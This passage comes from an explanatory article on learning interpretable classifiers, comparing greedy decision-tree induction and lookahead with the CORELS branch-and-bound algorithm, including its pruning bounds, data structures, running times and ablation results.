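*Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) gives an example of how many extra leaves greedy splitting can produce. The label depends on two of n features in the same way that the 100-record label depends on a and b, so a tree with four leaves can represent it. But no single feature is correlated with the label, so a program that splits on the most correlated feature may keep choosing irrelevant ones and build a tree with on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than guessing.

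Greedy learning can miss the best model even without such exact cancellation. If b held in 60% of the 100 records instead of half, a would show a small gain, but the first split would not change, because a would reach a Gini impurity of 0.48 and c would still reach 0.32. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) examines data in which small random shifts in the feature frequencies rule out exact balance, and finds that greedy trees can still need far more depth than the best tree. Blanc and colleagues exclude cancellation by studying monotone labels, where switching a feature on can change the label in only one direction. A tree with s leaves can represent some of these labels exactly, but every impurity-based method needs more leaves than any fixed power of s just to approximate them.

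These are worst cases, and they are compatible with greedy trees being good on most data.

### What greedy learning does well

The main advantage of greedy learning is speed. A greedy program sorts the values of each feature once and then scans them once for each level of the tree, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of records. This is why random forests and boosting, which combine hundreds of trees, still build each tree greedily.

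Kearns and Mansour also prove a guarantee for greedy splitting. They assume that however we reweight the records, some available question predicts the label with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, slightly better than a coin flip. Greedy splitting then drives the error below any chosen ε, with a tree whose size is bounded in terms of γ and ε. As ε shrinks, the bound grows exponentially for Gini impurity, more slowly for entropy, and only as a power of 1/ε for a criterion they propose, 2√(q(1 − q)). Even the smallest of these bounds is 10³²⁰⁰ splits when γ = ε = 0.1, so the theorem is useful mainly because it identifies the condition under which greedy learning makes steady progress. The 100 records violate that condition after the split on c, because if we weight the two labels equally within either group, a and b are each wrong exactly half the time.

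Murthy and Salzberg (1995) tested how greedy induction typically behaves in *Decision Tree Induction*. Optimal trees were too slow to compute at the time, so they drew random trees and labelled the leaves so that no two neighbouring regions had the same label. This guarantees that no smaller tree fits data that reach every leaf. They then sampled training sets from these trees and ran greedy induction on them more than 130,000 times. The following averages are for 1,000 noise-free records with two numerical features, without pruning. Each row covers 5,000 greedy trees.

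| Leaves, optimal tree | Leaves, greedy tree | Longest path, optimal | Longest path, greedy | Average tests per new case, optimal | Average tests per new case, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 40.4 | 5 | 9.3 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 71.7 | 6 | 11.5 | 6 | 5.8 |

The greedy tree uses almost the same number of tests on average, and sometimes slightly fewer. It can use fewer because the original tree is optimal in its number of leaves, not in its average number of tests. But the greedy tree's longest path is nearly twice as long. Most cases in it reach a leaf quickly, and a few go through a long series of tests.

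In Murthy and Salzberg's experiments, greedy trees were on average 12% to 29% larger than optimal ones. They conclude that this is not much larger, since the difference is mostly around one standard deviation. But the standard deviation describes how much individual trees vary, and the averages are precise. The data also favour greedy learning in one respect, because the random trees have thresholds at arbitrary points, so the exact balance that hides a and b in the 100 records will rarely occur. The choice between entropy, Gini impurity and a third criterion made no significant difference.

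### Looking a few steps ahead

An obvious remedy is to judge each split by how well the model can do after later splits. In the 100-record example, looking two steps ahead is enough, because splitting on a and then on b in each group leaves no errors, and no two steps starting with c can do as well. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives an example with the same kind of data, in which greedy splitting picks a noise feature but a search over trees of depth two finds the correct rule.

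But each additional step of lookahead multiplies the work by roughly the number of candidates, and any fixed number of steps can be too few. If the label is 1 when an odd number of three features are true, no two of the features give any information about the label, so a program that looks two steps ahead fails just as CART did with a and b.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART*, do not fix how many splits to look ahead. They grow an ordinary CART subtree below each candidate split and score the split by that subtree's error. On the 100 records, splitting on a would do very well, because b separates the labels perfectly once a is known. Growing these subtrees is slow, so the researchers also train a model to predict the error from simple properties of the group. Other recent methods, which *CLARITree* (2026) surveys briefly, keep several of the best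 candidates at each split, or look a short way ahead and then complete the tree greedily.

It is less clear how much lookahead helps on ordinary data. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a passenger-survival example in which CART reaches 90% accuracy with two-step lookahead and 85% without it. But Murthy and Salzberg, in *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction* (1995), found that greedy trees were just as accurate as trees built with lookahead, which takes much more computation. Lookahead sometimes produced trees that were both larger and less accurate, which they called pathology. This can happen because a program that looks two steps ahead still commits to a split before the rest of the tree is built. Last and Roizman later proposed a variant of C4.5 meant to prevent this, in *Avoiding the look-ahead pathology of decision tree learning*. Esmeir and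 Markovitch, in *Lookahead-based Algorithms for Anytime Induction of Decision Trees*, let the user decide how much time to spend, whereas ordinary greedy programs cannot use extra time to improve the tree.

### No measure of the distance

Neither greedy search nor limited lookahead shows how close its result is to optimal. When the greedy program stops at 0.26 on the 100 records, it has established only that adding one more rule doesn't lower the score. The empty list scores 0.50 and every other list has a penalty of at least 0.06, so the minimum score is between 0.06 and 0.26. We would have the same kind of evidence even if the greedy list were optimal.

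Murthy and Salzberg could measure the gap only because they generated their data from trees they knew were optimal. With real data, nobody knows the best list in advance. To tell whether a list with a score of 0.26 is good, we need a value that provably no list can beat, and it must be much closer to the true minimum than 0.06.

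## How lower bounds rule out most of the search space

On the 100 records, the greedy program stopped at a score of 0.26, while the best list at λ = 0.06 scores 0.12. An exact method has to find that list and prove that no other list scores lower. Ten candidate antecedents give 9,864,101 ordered prefixes, which a computer could score one by one, but the 122 antecedents in the recidivism data give far too many for that. CORELS instead uses *branch and bound*, which proves a list optimal while examining only a tiny share of the prefixes.

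### Branch and bound

Suppose a courier wants the shortest round trip from a depot through ten towns, and the best trip she has found is 280 km long. The first four legs of the next trip she considers already add up to 300 km. More legs can only add distance, so by adding four numbers she has ruled out all 720 trips that start with those legs, one for each order of the six remaining towns.

The method needs a way to build candidates piece by piece, called branching, and a *lower bound*. The lower bound is a number computed from an unfinished candidate, and no completion of that candidate can go below it. The courier's lower bound is the distance so far. For rule lists, the unfinished candidates are prefixes. The empty prefix branches into M prefixes with one antecedent, each of those branches into M − 1 prefixes with two, and so on.

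The program keeps a queue of prefixes that it may still extend, and the best score found so far, R′. It begins by scoring the empty list and putting the empty prefix in the queue. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Take a prefix out of the queue. If its lower bound is at least R′, drop it and take another.
2. Make every extension of it by one antecedent, and compute a lower bound for each.
3. If an extension's bound is at least R′, discard it, and with it every list that begins that way.
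4. Otherwise, add a default rule, score the resulting list, update R′ if the score is lower, and put the extension in the queue.

The search ends when the queue is empty, and the best list found is then optimal. Any other list either received a score no lower than R′ or begins with a discarded prefix. In the second case, its score is at least the value R′ had when the prefix was discarded, and R′ never rises during the search.

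*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order in which prefixes leave the queue changes the running time but not the result. Finding a good list early lowers R′, which lets the program discard more prefixes. Angelino and colleagues note that the search can therefore start from a list already found by another method, such as a greedy one.

### Errors that no later rule can undo

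Rule lists suit this method because the first matching rule decides a record's prediction. Once a prefix captures a record, no later rule can change what the list predicts for it, so the errors a prefix has already made are permanent. The penalty for its rules is permanent too. For a prefix of K antecedents and n training records, the lower bound is

b = (errors among the captured records) / n + λK

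The full score R of the prefix's own list is b plus the default rule's share of errors. The bound b also holds for any longer list that begins with the prefix. The first K rules of such a list capture the same records and predict the same labels, so the list makes the same errors on those records and perhaps more on the rest. It also has at least K rules, so its score cannot be below b. Angelino and colleagues call this the *hierarchical* bound, because b can only stay the same or rise when a prefix is extended.

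Adding rules to the end of a rule list can change predictions only for records that reach the default, so errors made by the earlier rules remain. In a tree that grows by splitting leaves, a later split can correct errors in any leaf.

In the 100-record example, the rule with c captures 50 records and gets 10 wrong, so the lower bound is b = 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. This bound is loose, since the best list that begins with c scores 0.26. But once the program has found the list that scores 0.12, it can still discard every list that begins with c, because none can score below 0.16.

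Any list that extends a prefix has at least one more rule, so it scores at least b + λ, a slightly tighter bound that takes essentially no extra computation. If b + λ is at least R′, the program can discard all the prefix's extensions, even when b itself is below R′. It still has to score the prefix's own list, which doesn't have the extra rule. Angelino and colleagues call this bound *one-step lookahead*. It is unrelated to the lookahead in greedy tree programs, which explores later splits.

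A short proof now shows that the two-rule list with a score of 0.12 is optimal for the 100 records. Any list with two or more rules has penalties of at least 0.12, so it cannot score lower. The only shorter lists are the empty list, which scores 0.50, and the ten one-rule lists, which each score at least 0.26.

A program finds the same proof by working through prefixes. These are the bounds for the ten possible first rules:

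| First rule | Score of the one-rule list | b | b + λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, not a, or not b | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| c or not c | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Any of the four conjunctions | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

If the program always extends the prefix with the lowest bound, it next takes one of the conjunctions and tries the nine possible second rules. One of these second rules completes an error-free list, and R′ drops to 0.12. Every prefix still in the queue has b + λ of at least 0.12, so the program discards them all. It has examined 20 of the 9,864,101 prefixes. Branch and bound ranks the conjunctions above c, the greedy program's first rule, because they have made no errors so far.

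### How many more rules are worth trying

Each further rule adds λ, so an extension with j more rules scores at least b + jλ. It can beat the best list found so far only if

j < (R′ − b) / λ

One-step lookahead is the case where even j = 1 fails this condition. For the empty prefix, b is 0, so the formula gives almost the same limit on length as the one derived earlier from the objective.

The limit on the number of rules is much tighter for a prefix that has already made errors. Suppose the best list found so far for the recidivism data has three rules and a training error of 33%, with λ = 0.005. Its score is 0.345, so a better list could have up to 68 rules. But a three-rule prefix with a lower bound of b = 0.33 can take at most two more. With 122 antecedents, there are 119 choices for the fourth rule and 118 for the fifth, so only 1 + 119 + 119 × 118 = 14,162 lists that begin with this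 prefix could still score better.

Summing these counts over the whole queue gives an upper bound on the remaining work. Angelino and colleagues use an easier-to-compute version of this sum to show the user how far the search has progressed.

### Rules that capture too little

In an optimal list, every rule correctly classifies at least a fraction λ of the n training records, since otherwise deleting it would lower the score. Every rule therefore also captures at least that many records. When the program adds an antecedent to a prefix, it counts the records that the new rule captures and how many of them it classifies correctly. If either number is below λn, the program discards the prefix and all its extensions, however low b is. This is safe because the rule captures the same records in every extension, so it fails there too.

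After the rule with c, only five records match "a and not b", less than the 6% that λ = 0.06 requires. The hierarchical bound alone would not yet discard the prefix "c, then a and not b", because the prefix's bound of 0.22 is below the greedy program's score of 0.26.

The same failure rules out many other lists. Adding more rules above "a and not b", along with c, can only take records away from it, so it still captures at most those five. Therefore, no optimal list has c anywhere above "a and not b". Angelino and colleagues prove that such rejections carry over to longer lists of preceding rules. An early version of their program stored the rejections, but the published version repeats the test for each new prefix, which gives the same answer.

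The test on correct predictions is stricter, but it rarely rejects additional rules. A rule predicts the majority label, so it is right on at least half of the records it captures. Only a rule whose support lies between λ and 2λ can pass the test on captured records and fail the one on correct predictions. For the recidivism data at λ = 0.005, these are rules that capture between 32 and 62 people. The program checks the number of captured records first because it is quicker to compute.

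The search could also use the argument against very common antecedents to discard any rule that leaves less than a fraction λ of the records for everything below it. Angelino and colleagues left this test out of their program because it brought no meaningful benefit in early trials.

### Keeping one order of the same antecedents

Rule lists that contain the same antecedents in different orders capture the same records in total. They can make different errors, because a record that matches two antecedents is captured by whichever comes first.

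The rules c and "a and b" together capture 70 of the 100 records in either order. With c first, the prefix makes 10 errors, all among the records that c captures. With "a and b" first, that rule correctly classifies all 25 records it captures, including five that c would have got wrong, so c then makes only 5 errors. The lower bound is 0.22 with c first and 0.17 with "a and b" first.

Both orders leave the same 30 records, so any rules that follow will capture the same records, make the same errors and add the same penalty. The difference of 0.05 therefore remains whenever both orders are extended with the same rules, and the program can discard the order with c first without extending it. This is the *permutation bound*. If two orders have the same b, the program can keep either one and discard the other. For example, all three recidivism rules predict yes, so their six orders score the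 same and the search needs to extend only one.

Angelino and colleagues calculate how much the permutation bound shrinks the search space when the only other bound is a limit on length. Keeping one order of each set of k − 1 antecedents before adding a k-th divides the number of prefixes of length k by (k − 1)!. For 100 antecedents and at most five rules, the total falls from 9.1 × 10⁹ to 3.9 × 10⁸, a factor of about 23. For 1,000 antecedents and at most ten rules, it falls from 9.6 × 10²⁹ to 2.7 × 10²⁴, a factor of about 360,000. That is still too many prefixes to search, so the other bounds are needed too.

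The argument uses only the fact that the two prefixes capture the same records, so it also applies to prefixes with different antecedents or lengths. The program can discard whichever prefix has the higher b. Angelino and colleagues call this the *equivalent-support bound*. For example, the single antecedent a captures the same 50 records as "a and b" followed by "a and not b". The single rule makes 25 errors and has a bound of 0.31, while the two conjunctions make no errors and have a bound of 0.12. Every continuation is therefore better after the conjunctions, although they use one more rule.

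One complication in the proof is that a continuation might use an antecedent that already appears in one of the two prefixes, so it can follow only the other. But the antecedent would capture nothing there, because both prefixes capture the same records. The support test therefore rules out that continuation in any optimal list.

CORELS uses only the permutation version, because its creators have not found an efficient way to look up prefixes by the records they capture. They also prove a result for prefixes p and P that capture nearly the same records, differing on a fraction χ of the data. If the best list that begins with p scores m, then every list that begins with P scores at least

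m + b(P) − b(p) − χ

So if the search has shown that no extension of p beats R′, and b(P) exceeds b(p) by at least χ, it could discard P too. CORELS doesn't use this bound either.

### Errors that every list must make

The hierarchical bound counts only errors the prefix has already made. For the empty prefix it is zero, even if the data are so noisy that no list can do well. Some of the errors caused by noise can be identified in advance. If two records match exactly the same candidate antecedents but have different labels, every list gets one of them wrong.

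Angelino and colleagues turn this into the *equivalent-points bound*. They group the training records so that all the records in a group match the same antecedents. In each group, a list errs at least as often as the rarer label occurs. Let b₀ be the total number of rarer labels among the records that a prefix has not captured, divided by n. Every list that begins with the prefix then scores at least

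b + b₀

and every longer one scores at least b + b₀ + λ.

When a later rule captures some of these groups, b₀ falls, so the proof has to show that the bound still holds. The rule predicts the same label for every point in a group it captures, so it makes at least as many errors there as there are points with the group's less common label. These errors count toward b, which therefore rises by at least as much as b₀ falls.

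Of the 100 records, twenty have a and b true and c false, all with label 0. If two of those labels were 1 instead, the optimal list would still predict 0 for all twenty, so it would make two errors and score 0.14. Lists with fewer than two rules would score 0.28 or more.

The earlier proof no longer works, because the penalties alone guarantee only that a list with two or more rules scores at least 0.12. When the program finds the list that scores 0.14, two conjunctions in the queue still have b + λ = 0.12, so the optimum could lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.14. The program has to try nine more second rules for each of these conjunctions, and it examines 38 prefixes in total.

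The equivalent-points bound closes the gap because the two changed records match the same antecedents as the other eighteen, so every list makes at least two errors. A list with two or more rules therefore scores at least 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14, and the search ends after 20 prefixes, as it did before the change.

The saving is much larger on noisy data. The six recidivism attributes allow at most 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 combinations of values, so the 6,217 people in the training data average at least 19 per combination. Many combinations include both people who reoffended and people who did not. Suppose these mixed combinations force errors on 31% of the records (an invented figure). If the best list scores 0.345 and λ is 0.005, a better list can then have at most six rules, whereas the penalty alone would allow 68.

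Angelino and colleagues removed one bound at a time. The search's performance suffered most without the equivalent-points bound on the recidivism data, and without the permutation bound on the smaller set of police stops. So performance depends on the data as well as on the number of antecedents.

The forced errors also depend on the antecedents. A 27-year-old and a 44-year-old who differ only in age count as identical, because both fall into the 26–45 bin. Finer bins would separate them and might allow a more accurate list, but they would also add candidates and weaken the bound.

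### What the certificate covers

When the queue is empty, CORELS has a *certificate of optimality*, a proof that no list built from the candidate antecedents has a lower R on the training data at the chosen λ. A reader can check the proof for the 100 records in a few lines, but for real data it consists of millions of discarded prefixes, so the reader has to trust the theorems and the program that applies them.

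The certificate implies something that does not mention λ. Suppose the optimal list has error E and K rules, and another list has error E′ and K′ rules. Since the other list cannot score lower,

E′ ≥ E − λ(K′ − K)

No list of the same length or shorter makes fewer training errors than the optimal list. A longer list can have a lower training error, but by at most λ for each extra rule. For example, a three-rule recidivism list that is optimal at λ = 0.005 has a training error at most 3.5 percentage points above that of any ten-rule list.

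This also lets us measure how far other models are from the best. The greedy list for the 100 records is exactly 0.14 above the minimum. Angelino and colleagues point out that even an unfinished search gives a partial guarantee. Either the best list found so far is optimal, or the optimum is no lower than the smallest bound in the queue.

CORELS discards any prefix whose bound equals R′, so it can miss ties, and its certificate does not show that the optimal list is unique. Four lists tie at 0.12 in the original 100-record example. Two use the conjunctions that predict 0, in either order, and two use the conjunctions that predict 1.

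The certificate also doesn't apply to lists with other antecedents or to new people. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ten overlapping training sets from the recidivism data, any two of which shared eight-ninths of their records. At λ = 0.01, five of the optimal lists predicted yes for people with more than 3 priors and for men with a juvenile offence. Three replaced the juvenile rule with one for men aged 18–20, and the other two used three rules. CORELS proved each list optimal for its own training set. At λ = 0.02, all ten runs returned the same single rule, "more than 3 priors". So small changes in the data can change which list is optimal, at least when λ is small enough for several lists to score almost the same.

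### Which bounds survive a change of objective

Some of these bounds rely only on errors that a rule list cannot undo or avoid, so they hold under many objectives. The support and permutation bounds compare a list with another list made by deleting a rule or reordering the rules. They fail if a new objective forbids that second list or scores it differently.

If rules with more conditions carry larger penalties, as Yu and colleagues propose, every bound still holds with at most small changes. Deleting a rule removes its penalty, so each rule in an optimal list has to classify correctly a fraction of the records at least as large as that penalty. One-step lookahead has to use the smallest penalty among the remaining antecedents. The permutation bound needs no change, because reordering the antecedents leaves their total penalty the same.

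Chen and Rudin (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, report that almost none of the logic of CORELS applies to falling rule lists, in which the probability of a positive outcome must fall from rule to rule. The support bounds fail because deleting a rule can break the required order.

The permutation bound fails as well. Chen and Rudin prove that in an optimal falling list, every rule above the default predicts the positive label, so different orders of the same rules make the same errors. But the next rule's probability can't exceed that of the last rule in the prefix, and this limit depends on the order. If the program kept only one of the tied orders, it might discard the only one that a good next rule could follow.

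The restriction also gives Chen and Rudin a new bound. They show that any continuation of a prefix can be replaced, without a worse score, by at most one further rule and a default, if that rule may use any condition at all. Let the last rule of the prefix have a positive share α, and let p positives and q negatives remain. If a missed positive counts w times and each rule costs C, the continuation adds at least the smallest of

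- p(1/α − 1)/n + C, for one more rule that captures all the remaining positives;
- wp/n, if the default predicts negative for everyone left;
- q/n, if the default predicts positive for everyone left.

The first formula holds because the new rule's positive share cannot exceed α. Suppose 20 positives and 40 negatives remain from 100 records, with α = 0.8, w = 1 and C = 0.01. A rule that captures all 20 positives must also capture at least 5 negatives, so it adds at least 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The other two options add 0.20 and 0.40. The smallest of these is 0.06, so the bound for this prefix is its existing errors and penalties plus 0.06.

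Chen and Rudin use this bound to prune a random search, which builds many lists and returns the best one. The search does not examine or rule out every list, so it cannot prove that the list it returns is optimal. They think an exhaustive search would be feasible because falling rule lists are a small subset of all rule lists.

A fairness constraint might require that the list predict yes about equally often for two groups of people. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Integer Linear Programming to Learn Optimal Fair Rule Lists*, study a version of CORELS that accepts only lists whose unfairness stays below a chosen limit. The hierarchical bound is still correct, because a constraint can only raise the lowest possible score. But it discards fewer prefixes, because the best fair list usually scores higher than the best list overall, which keeps R′ higher.

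The permutation bound is no longer correct when the rule list must also be fair. The order with the fewest errors may lead only to unfair lists, while a slightly worse order leads to a fair one, so a program that kept only the first order could miss the best fair list. The support theorems also no longer hold, because deleting a rule can make a fair list unfair.

Aïvodji and colleagues compensate with a test that checks accuracy and fairness together. They describe any finished list by four whole numbers, the true positives and false positives in each of the two groups. The records a prefix captures restrict the range of each number. They discard the prefix if no four numbers within these ranges could belong to a list that is both accurate enough to beat R′ and fair enough to meet the fairness limit.

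The fairness requirement alone can sometimes rule out a prefix. Suppose each group has 50 people, and a prefix predicts yes for 30 people in one group and no for 30 in the other. The first group will end with at least 60% predicted yes and the second with at most 40%. If the limit on the difference is 5 percentage points, no later rule can bring the list within it, because the prefix's predictions, like its errors, are permanent.

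## How the CORELS algorithm searches, and what it costs

Even with all the bounds, CORELS needs about 28 million prefix evaluations to prove the recidivism list optimal at λ = 0.005. It finishes in about a minute because each evaluation takes only a few microseconds.

### One pass through the inner loop

CORELS represents each antecedent as a *bit vector*, with a 1 for each training record the antecedent applies to and a 0 for each of the others. The labels form another vector. To find the records that match two antecedents, the program combines their vectors with a logical AND, then counts the ones in the result. A 64-bit processor handles 64 records at a time, so combining two vectors for the 6,217 recidivism records takes 98 operations. *Systems Optimizations for Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (Larus-Stone, Angelino and colleagues, 2018) reports that these vector operations account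 for most of the running time.

Each pass takes one prefix from the queue and works out which records it leaves uncaptured. The program then tries every antecedent that is not yet in the prefix as the next rule, where n is the number of records and R′ the best score so far:

1. AND the antecedent's vector with the uncaptured records, which gives the records the new rule captures. If there are fewer than λn, discard the extension.
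2. AND the result with the labels to find the majority label and the number of correct predictions. If that number is below λn, discard the extension.
3. Add λ and the new rule's errors to the parent's lower bound. If the new bound b is at least R′, discard the extension.
4. Count the labels among the records that are still uncaptured. This gives the errors of the default rule, and so the score of the extension as a finished list. If it is below R′, save the list as the new best.
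5. Count the errors b₀ that the uncaptured records force on every list. If b + b₀ + λ is at least R′, discard the extension.
6. Look for another order of the same antecedents among the prefixes already stored. If one has a bound at least as low, discard the extension. Otherwise, store it and put it in the queue.

An extension that fails at step 1 costs only one AND and one count.

In the 100-record example with λ = 0.06, suppose the program has scored the ten one-rule lists, so that R′ is 0.26. It now extends the prefix "a and b", which has made no errors and leaves 75 records. Three of the nine possible extensions show how the steps can end:

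| Next antecedent | Records captured | Errors among them | b | Score as a finished list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 50 | 25 | 0.37 | not computed | discarded at step 3 |
| c | 45 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.27 | stored |
| neither a nor b | 25 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | new best list, then discarded at step 5 |

Step 5 stores nothing for the last extension, because any longer list would score at least 0.18. The program then deletes every stored prefix whose bound is at least R′ − λ, which is now 0.06. No prefixes remain, so the search ends.

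Steps 3 and 4 reuse the parent's bound and never recount the errors of earlier rules, so adding a tenth rule to a prefix takes no more computation than adding a second.

### What the program keeps in memory

CORELS stores the surviving prefixes in a *prefix tree*. Each node is one rule, and the path from the root to a node gives a prefix, so prefixes that begin with the same rules share nodes. A node holds the index of its antecedent, the predicted label, the bounds b and b₀, and a list of the extensions that are still possible. CORELS computes the vector of uncaptured records once for each prefix it takes from the queue and reuses it for all of that prefix's extensions.

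The queue contains pointers to the leaves of this tree, and each entry represents all the extensions of a prefix. Angelino and colleagues point out that with 1,000 antecedents, this makes the queue nearly 1,000 times shorter than it would be with one entry per extension.

The program cleans up the tree whenever it finds a better list, and it also deletes any node that has lost all its children. The standard C++ priority queue gives access only to its top entry, so the program marks unwanted leaves as deleted and frees their memory when they reach the top.

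The third structure is a map that enforces the permutation bound. Each key is the set of antecedents in a prefix, sorted by index, so all orders of the same antecedents share one key. Each entry records the best order found so far and its bound. If a new order has a lower bound, it replaces the old one, and the program deletes the old prefix and everything below it in the tree. If the bounds are equal, the older prefix stays.

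Larus-Stone and colleagues cut the map's memory to a third by storing each antecedent's index in 16 bits, which limits the program to 65,536 candidates, and recording the order of the antecedents in a short array of bytes. The map saves far more memory than it uses. On a laptop, with 566,839 records of New York police stops and λ = 0.01, the search took 80 seconds and 26 MB with the map, compared with more than four hours and 1.3 GB without it.

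### The order of the search

CORELS can go through the prefixes in its queue breadth-first (all the one-rule prefixes, then all the two-rule prefixes, and so on), depth-first, by lowest bound, by lowest score, or by a measure called *curiosity*.

Curiosity is a forecast of a prefix's final score, assuming that further rules will, on average, capture as many records and make as many errors as the existing ones until no records remain. If a prefix with bound b captures a fraction s of the records, the finished list will then have 1/s times as many rules and errors, so the forecast is b/s. In the 100-record example, "a and b" captures a quarter of the records and has a bound of 0.06, so its curiosity is 0.24, the penalty for four error-free rules. The prefix c has a curiosity of 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. The program extends the prefix with the lowest curiosity first.

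Angelino and colleagues found that ordering the search by curiosity dramatically shortened some small searches, but they did not publish those runs. They generally recommend taking the prefix with the lowest bound first. Larus-Stone and colleagues also tried following random paths down the tree, which needs no queue, but this did worse than every method that used the queue.

The search order usually has a limited effect on the amount of work. To prove optimality, the program must examine every prefix that the final value of R′ cannot rule out, whatever the order. A good order only avoids the extra prefixes that the program would extend before R′ reaches that value, and R′ usually reaches it quickly.

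### Running times

Angelino and colleagues timed CORELS on the smaller set of police stops, with 46 antecedents and ten overlapping training sets of 50,743 records each. They had repeated some of the rare stops that turned up a weapon, to balance the classes. Each run used one thread of a 2.2 GHz server processor. The times and counts below are averages over the ten training sets.

| λ | Total time | Time until the best list appeared | Rules in the optimal list | Longest prefix evaluated | Prefixes evaluated | Largest queue |
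|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.61 s | 0.002 s | 2 | 6 | 70,000 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 70 s | 0.008 s | 3 | 11 | 7.5 million | 130,000 |
| 0.0025 | 1,600 s | 56 s | 6–10 | 16–17 | 150 million | 2.5 million |

Dividing λ by 16 made the search about 2,600 times longer. With a smaller λ, a prefix can take many more rules before its bound reaches R′, so the program has to search longer lists.

CORELS spends nearly all its time proving that the best list it has found is optimal. At λ = 0.01, it found the best list after 8 milliseconds and needed another 70 seconds to finish the proof. At λ = 0.0025, finding the best list took 56 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 74 seconds, so some training sets were much harder than others.

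The number of records has less effect on running time. On the same server, each evaluation took about 2.3 microseconds for the recidivism data and about 9 for the police stops, which have eight times as many records. Larus-Stone and colleagues ran seven data sets on a laptop at λ = 0.01. The 566,839 police stops took 80 seconds, but a breast cancer data set with 684 records took 53 minutes and 3 GB of memory. The recidivism data took 0.86 seconds, while at λ = 0.005 a laptop needed 36 seconds for the same problem, about forty times as long.

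### Removing one part at a time

Angelino and colleagues measured these slowdowns when they removed one part of the algorithm at a time.

| Part removed | Recidivism (λ = 0.005, 122 antecedents) | Police stops (λ = 0.01, 46 antecedents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Lowest-bound-first order (breadth-first instead) | 1.1 times slower | 2.0 times |
| Both support tests | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
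| One-step lookahead | 13 times | 1.6 times |
| Permutation map | 8.4 times | over 68 times |
| Equivalent-points bound | over 180 times | 3.8 times |

The two "over" figures come from runs that never finished. Without the equivalent-points bound, the recidivism searches reached prefixes of at least 11 rules, whereas the full algorithm never went beyond five. The researchers stopped these searches after more than two hours, when they had used about 250 GB of memory. Three of the ten searches had not found the best list by then. On the police-stop data, the runs without the map ended at 100 million tree nodes, after an average of 73 minutes. The researchers let one continue, and it took more than two days to finish.

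The paper does not explain why the crucial part differs between the two data sets, but unavoidable errors and the depth of the search may explain it. In the recidivism data, many people with identical attributes have different outcomes, and the errors this forces probably account for much of the best list's error rate. On the police stops, the search reaches prefixes of 11 rules. Discarding redundant orders saves far more work in a deep search, because ten antecedents have 3.6 million possible orders and four have only 24. The laptop results fit this explanation. The map made the recidivism search 8.4 times faster at λ = 0.005, but only 1.7 times faster at λ = 0.01, where the search is shallow.

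### Brute force, and a computer from 1984

The 2.5 × 10¹⁰ recidivism prefixes up to length five are about 900 times as many as CORELS evaluates.

Angelino and colleagues also ask why nobody built such an algorithm when CART appeared in 1984. They assume that computing power doubled every 18 months until 2006, estimate a total gain of 32,000 times, and conclude that their 36-second run would have taken 13.5 days in 1984. That period has 14.7 doublings, a gain of about 26,000 times, so 11 days is closer. Either way, a researcher in 1984 would have waited more than a week for a three-rule list, even with bounds and data structures that did not exist yet.

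### Stopping before the proof is complete

Even an unfinished search gives a bound on how much better any other list could be than the best one found so far. In the 100-record example, after the program has scored the ten one-rule lists, the best score is 0.26. The smallest value of b + λ in the queue is 0.12, for the conjunctions, so the optimum lies between 0.12 and 0.26, and the current list is at most 0.14 above it. Closing that gap might take two more evaluations or thousands, but the guarantee holds at every point in the search.

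The gap is easiest to follow when the program takes the prefix with the lowest bound first, because the next prefix then has the lowest bound in the queue. A depth-first search may find good lists early while a prefix with a very low bound is still at the back of the queue.

The list from an interrupted run is often closer to optimal than the search has proved. Seven of the ten recidivism runs without the equivalent-points bound had already found the optimal list when they ran out of memory. In the run whose progress the paper plots, the lower bound was still far below the list's score at that point. The CORELS website recommends stopping after a fixed number of nodes when a full search is not feasible.

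### Where the search becomes too expensive

Angelino and colleagues expect CORELS to have trouble proving optimality when many relevant features are highly correlated. If each rule in a good three-rule list has ten nearly identical versions, such as ones that use slightly different measures of criminal history, then 1,000 lists have almost the same score. The permutation map keeps one order of each list's rules, but it does not merge lists with different antecedents, so the program has to rule out all 1,000 separately. The bound for prefixes that capture nearly the same records might help, but CORELS does not use it.

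The number of candidate antecedents also grows quickly with the number of features. A data set with 100 yes/no features has 4,950 pairs of features, which together with the single features make 5,050 antecedents. Evaluating every two-rule prefix would take 25 million evaluations, about as many as the entire recidivism search. The researchers say they were aiming for problems with about 1,000 antecedents and lists of at most ten rules.

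One remedy is to give CORELS fewer candidates. *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025) compares running CORELS on all the frequent conditions in a data set with running it on a small selection made by a neural network. On one data set, the selection reduced the candidates from 37,104 to 837 and the running time by a factor of 27. Cutting the candidates by a factor of 44 would normally speed up a full search by more than that, so either these searches needed few steps or they stopped at a limit before completing the proof. Even a completed proof that a rule list is the best one built from the 837 candidates would not show that it is the best one built from all 37,104.

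CORELS accepts only yes/no features and yes/no labels, so ages and other numbers must be divided into bins, and finer bins make the search harder. It also runs on a single thread. Larus-Stone and colleagues list parallel versions and special hardware as future work.

### The software, and whether anything has replaced it

The original C++ program is public, and there are packages for R and Python. Eddelbuettel, Larus-Stone and Angelino (2026) released version 0.0.6 of the R package, *corels*, on 28 August 2026. The latest version of the Python package, 1.1.29, dates from 20 July 2019, according to piwheels' *corels* (2019). PyPI's *Python binding of the CORELS algorithm* provides it only as source code, which users have to compile.

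The default settings matter, because they can end a search before the proof is complete:

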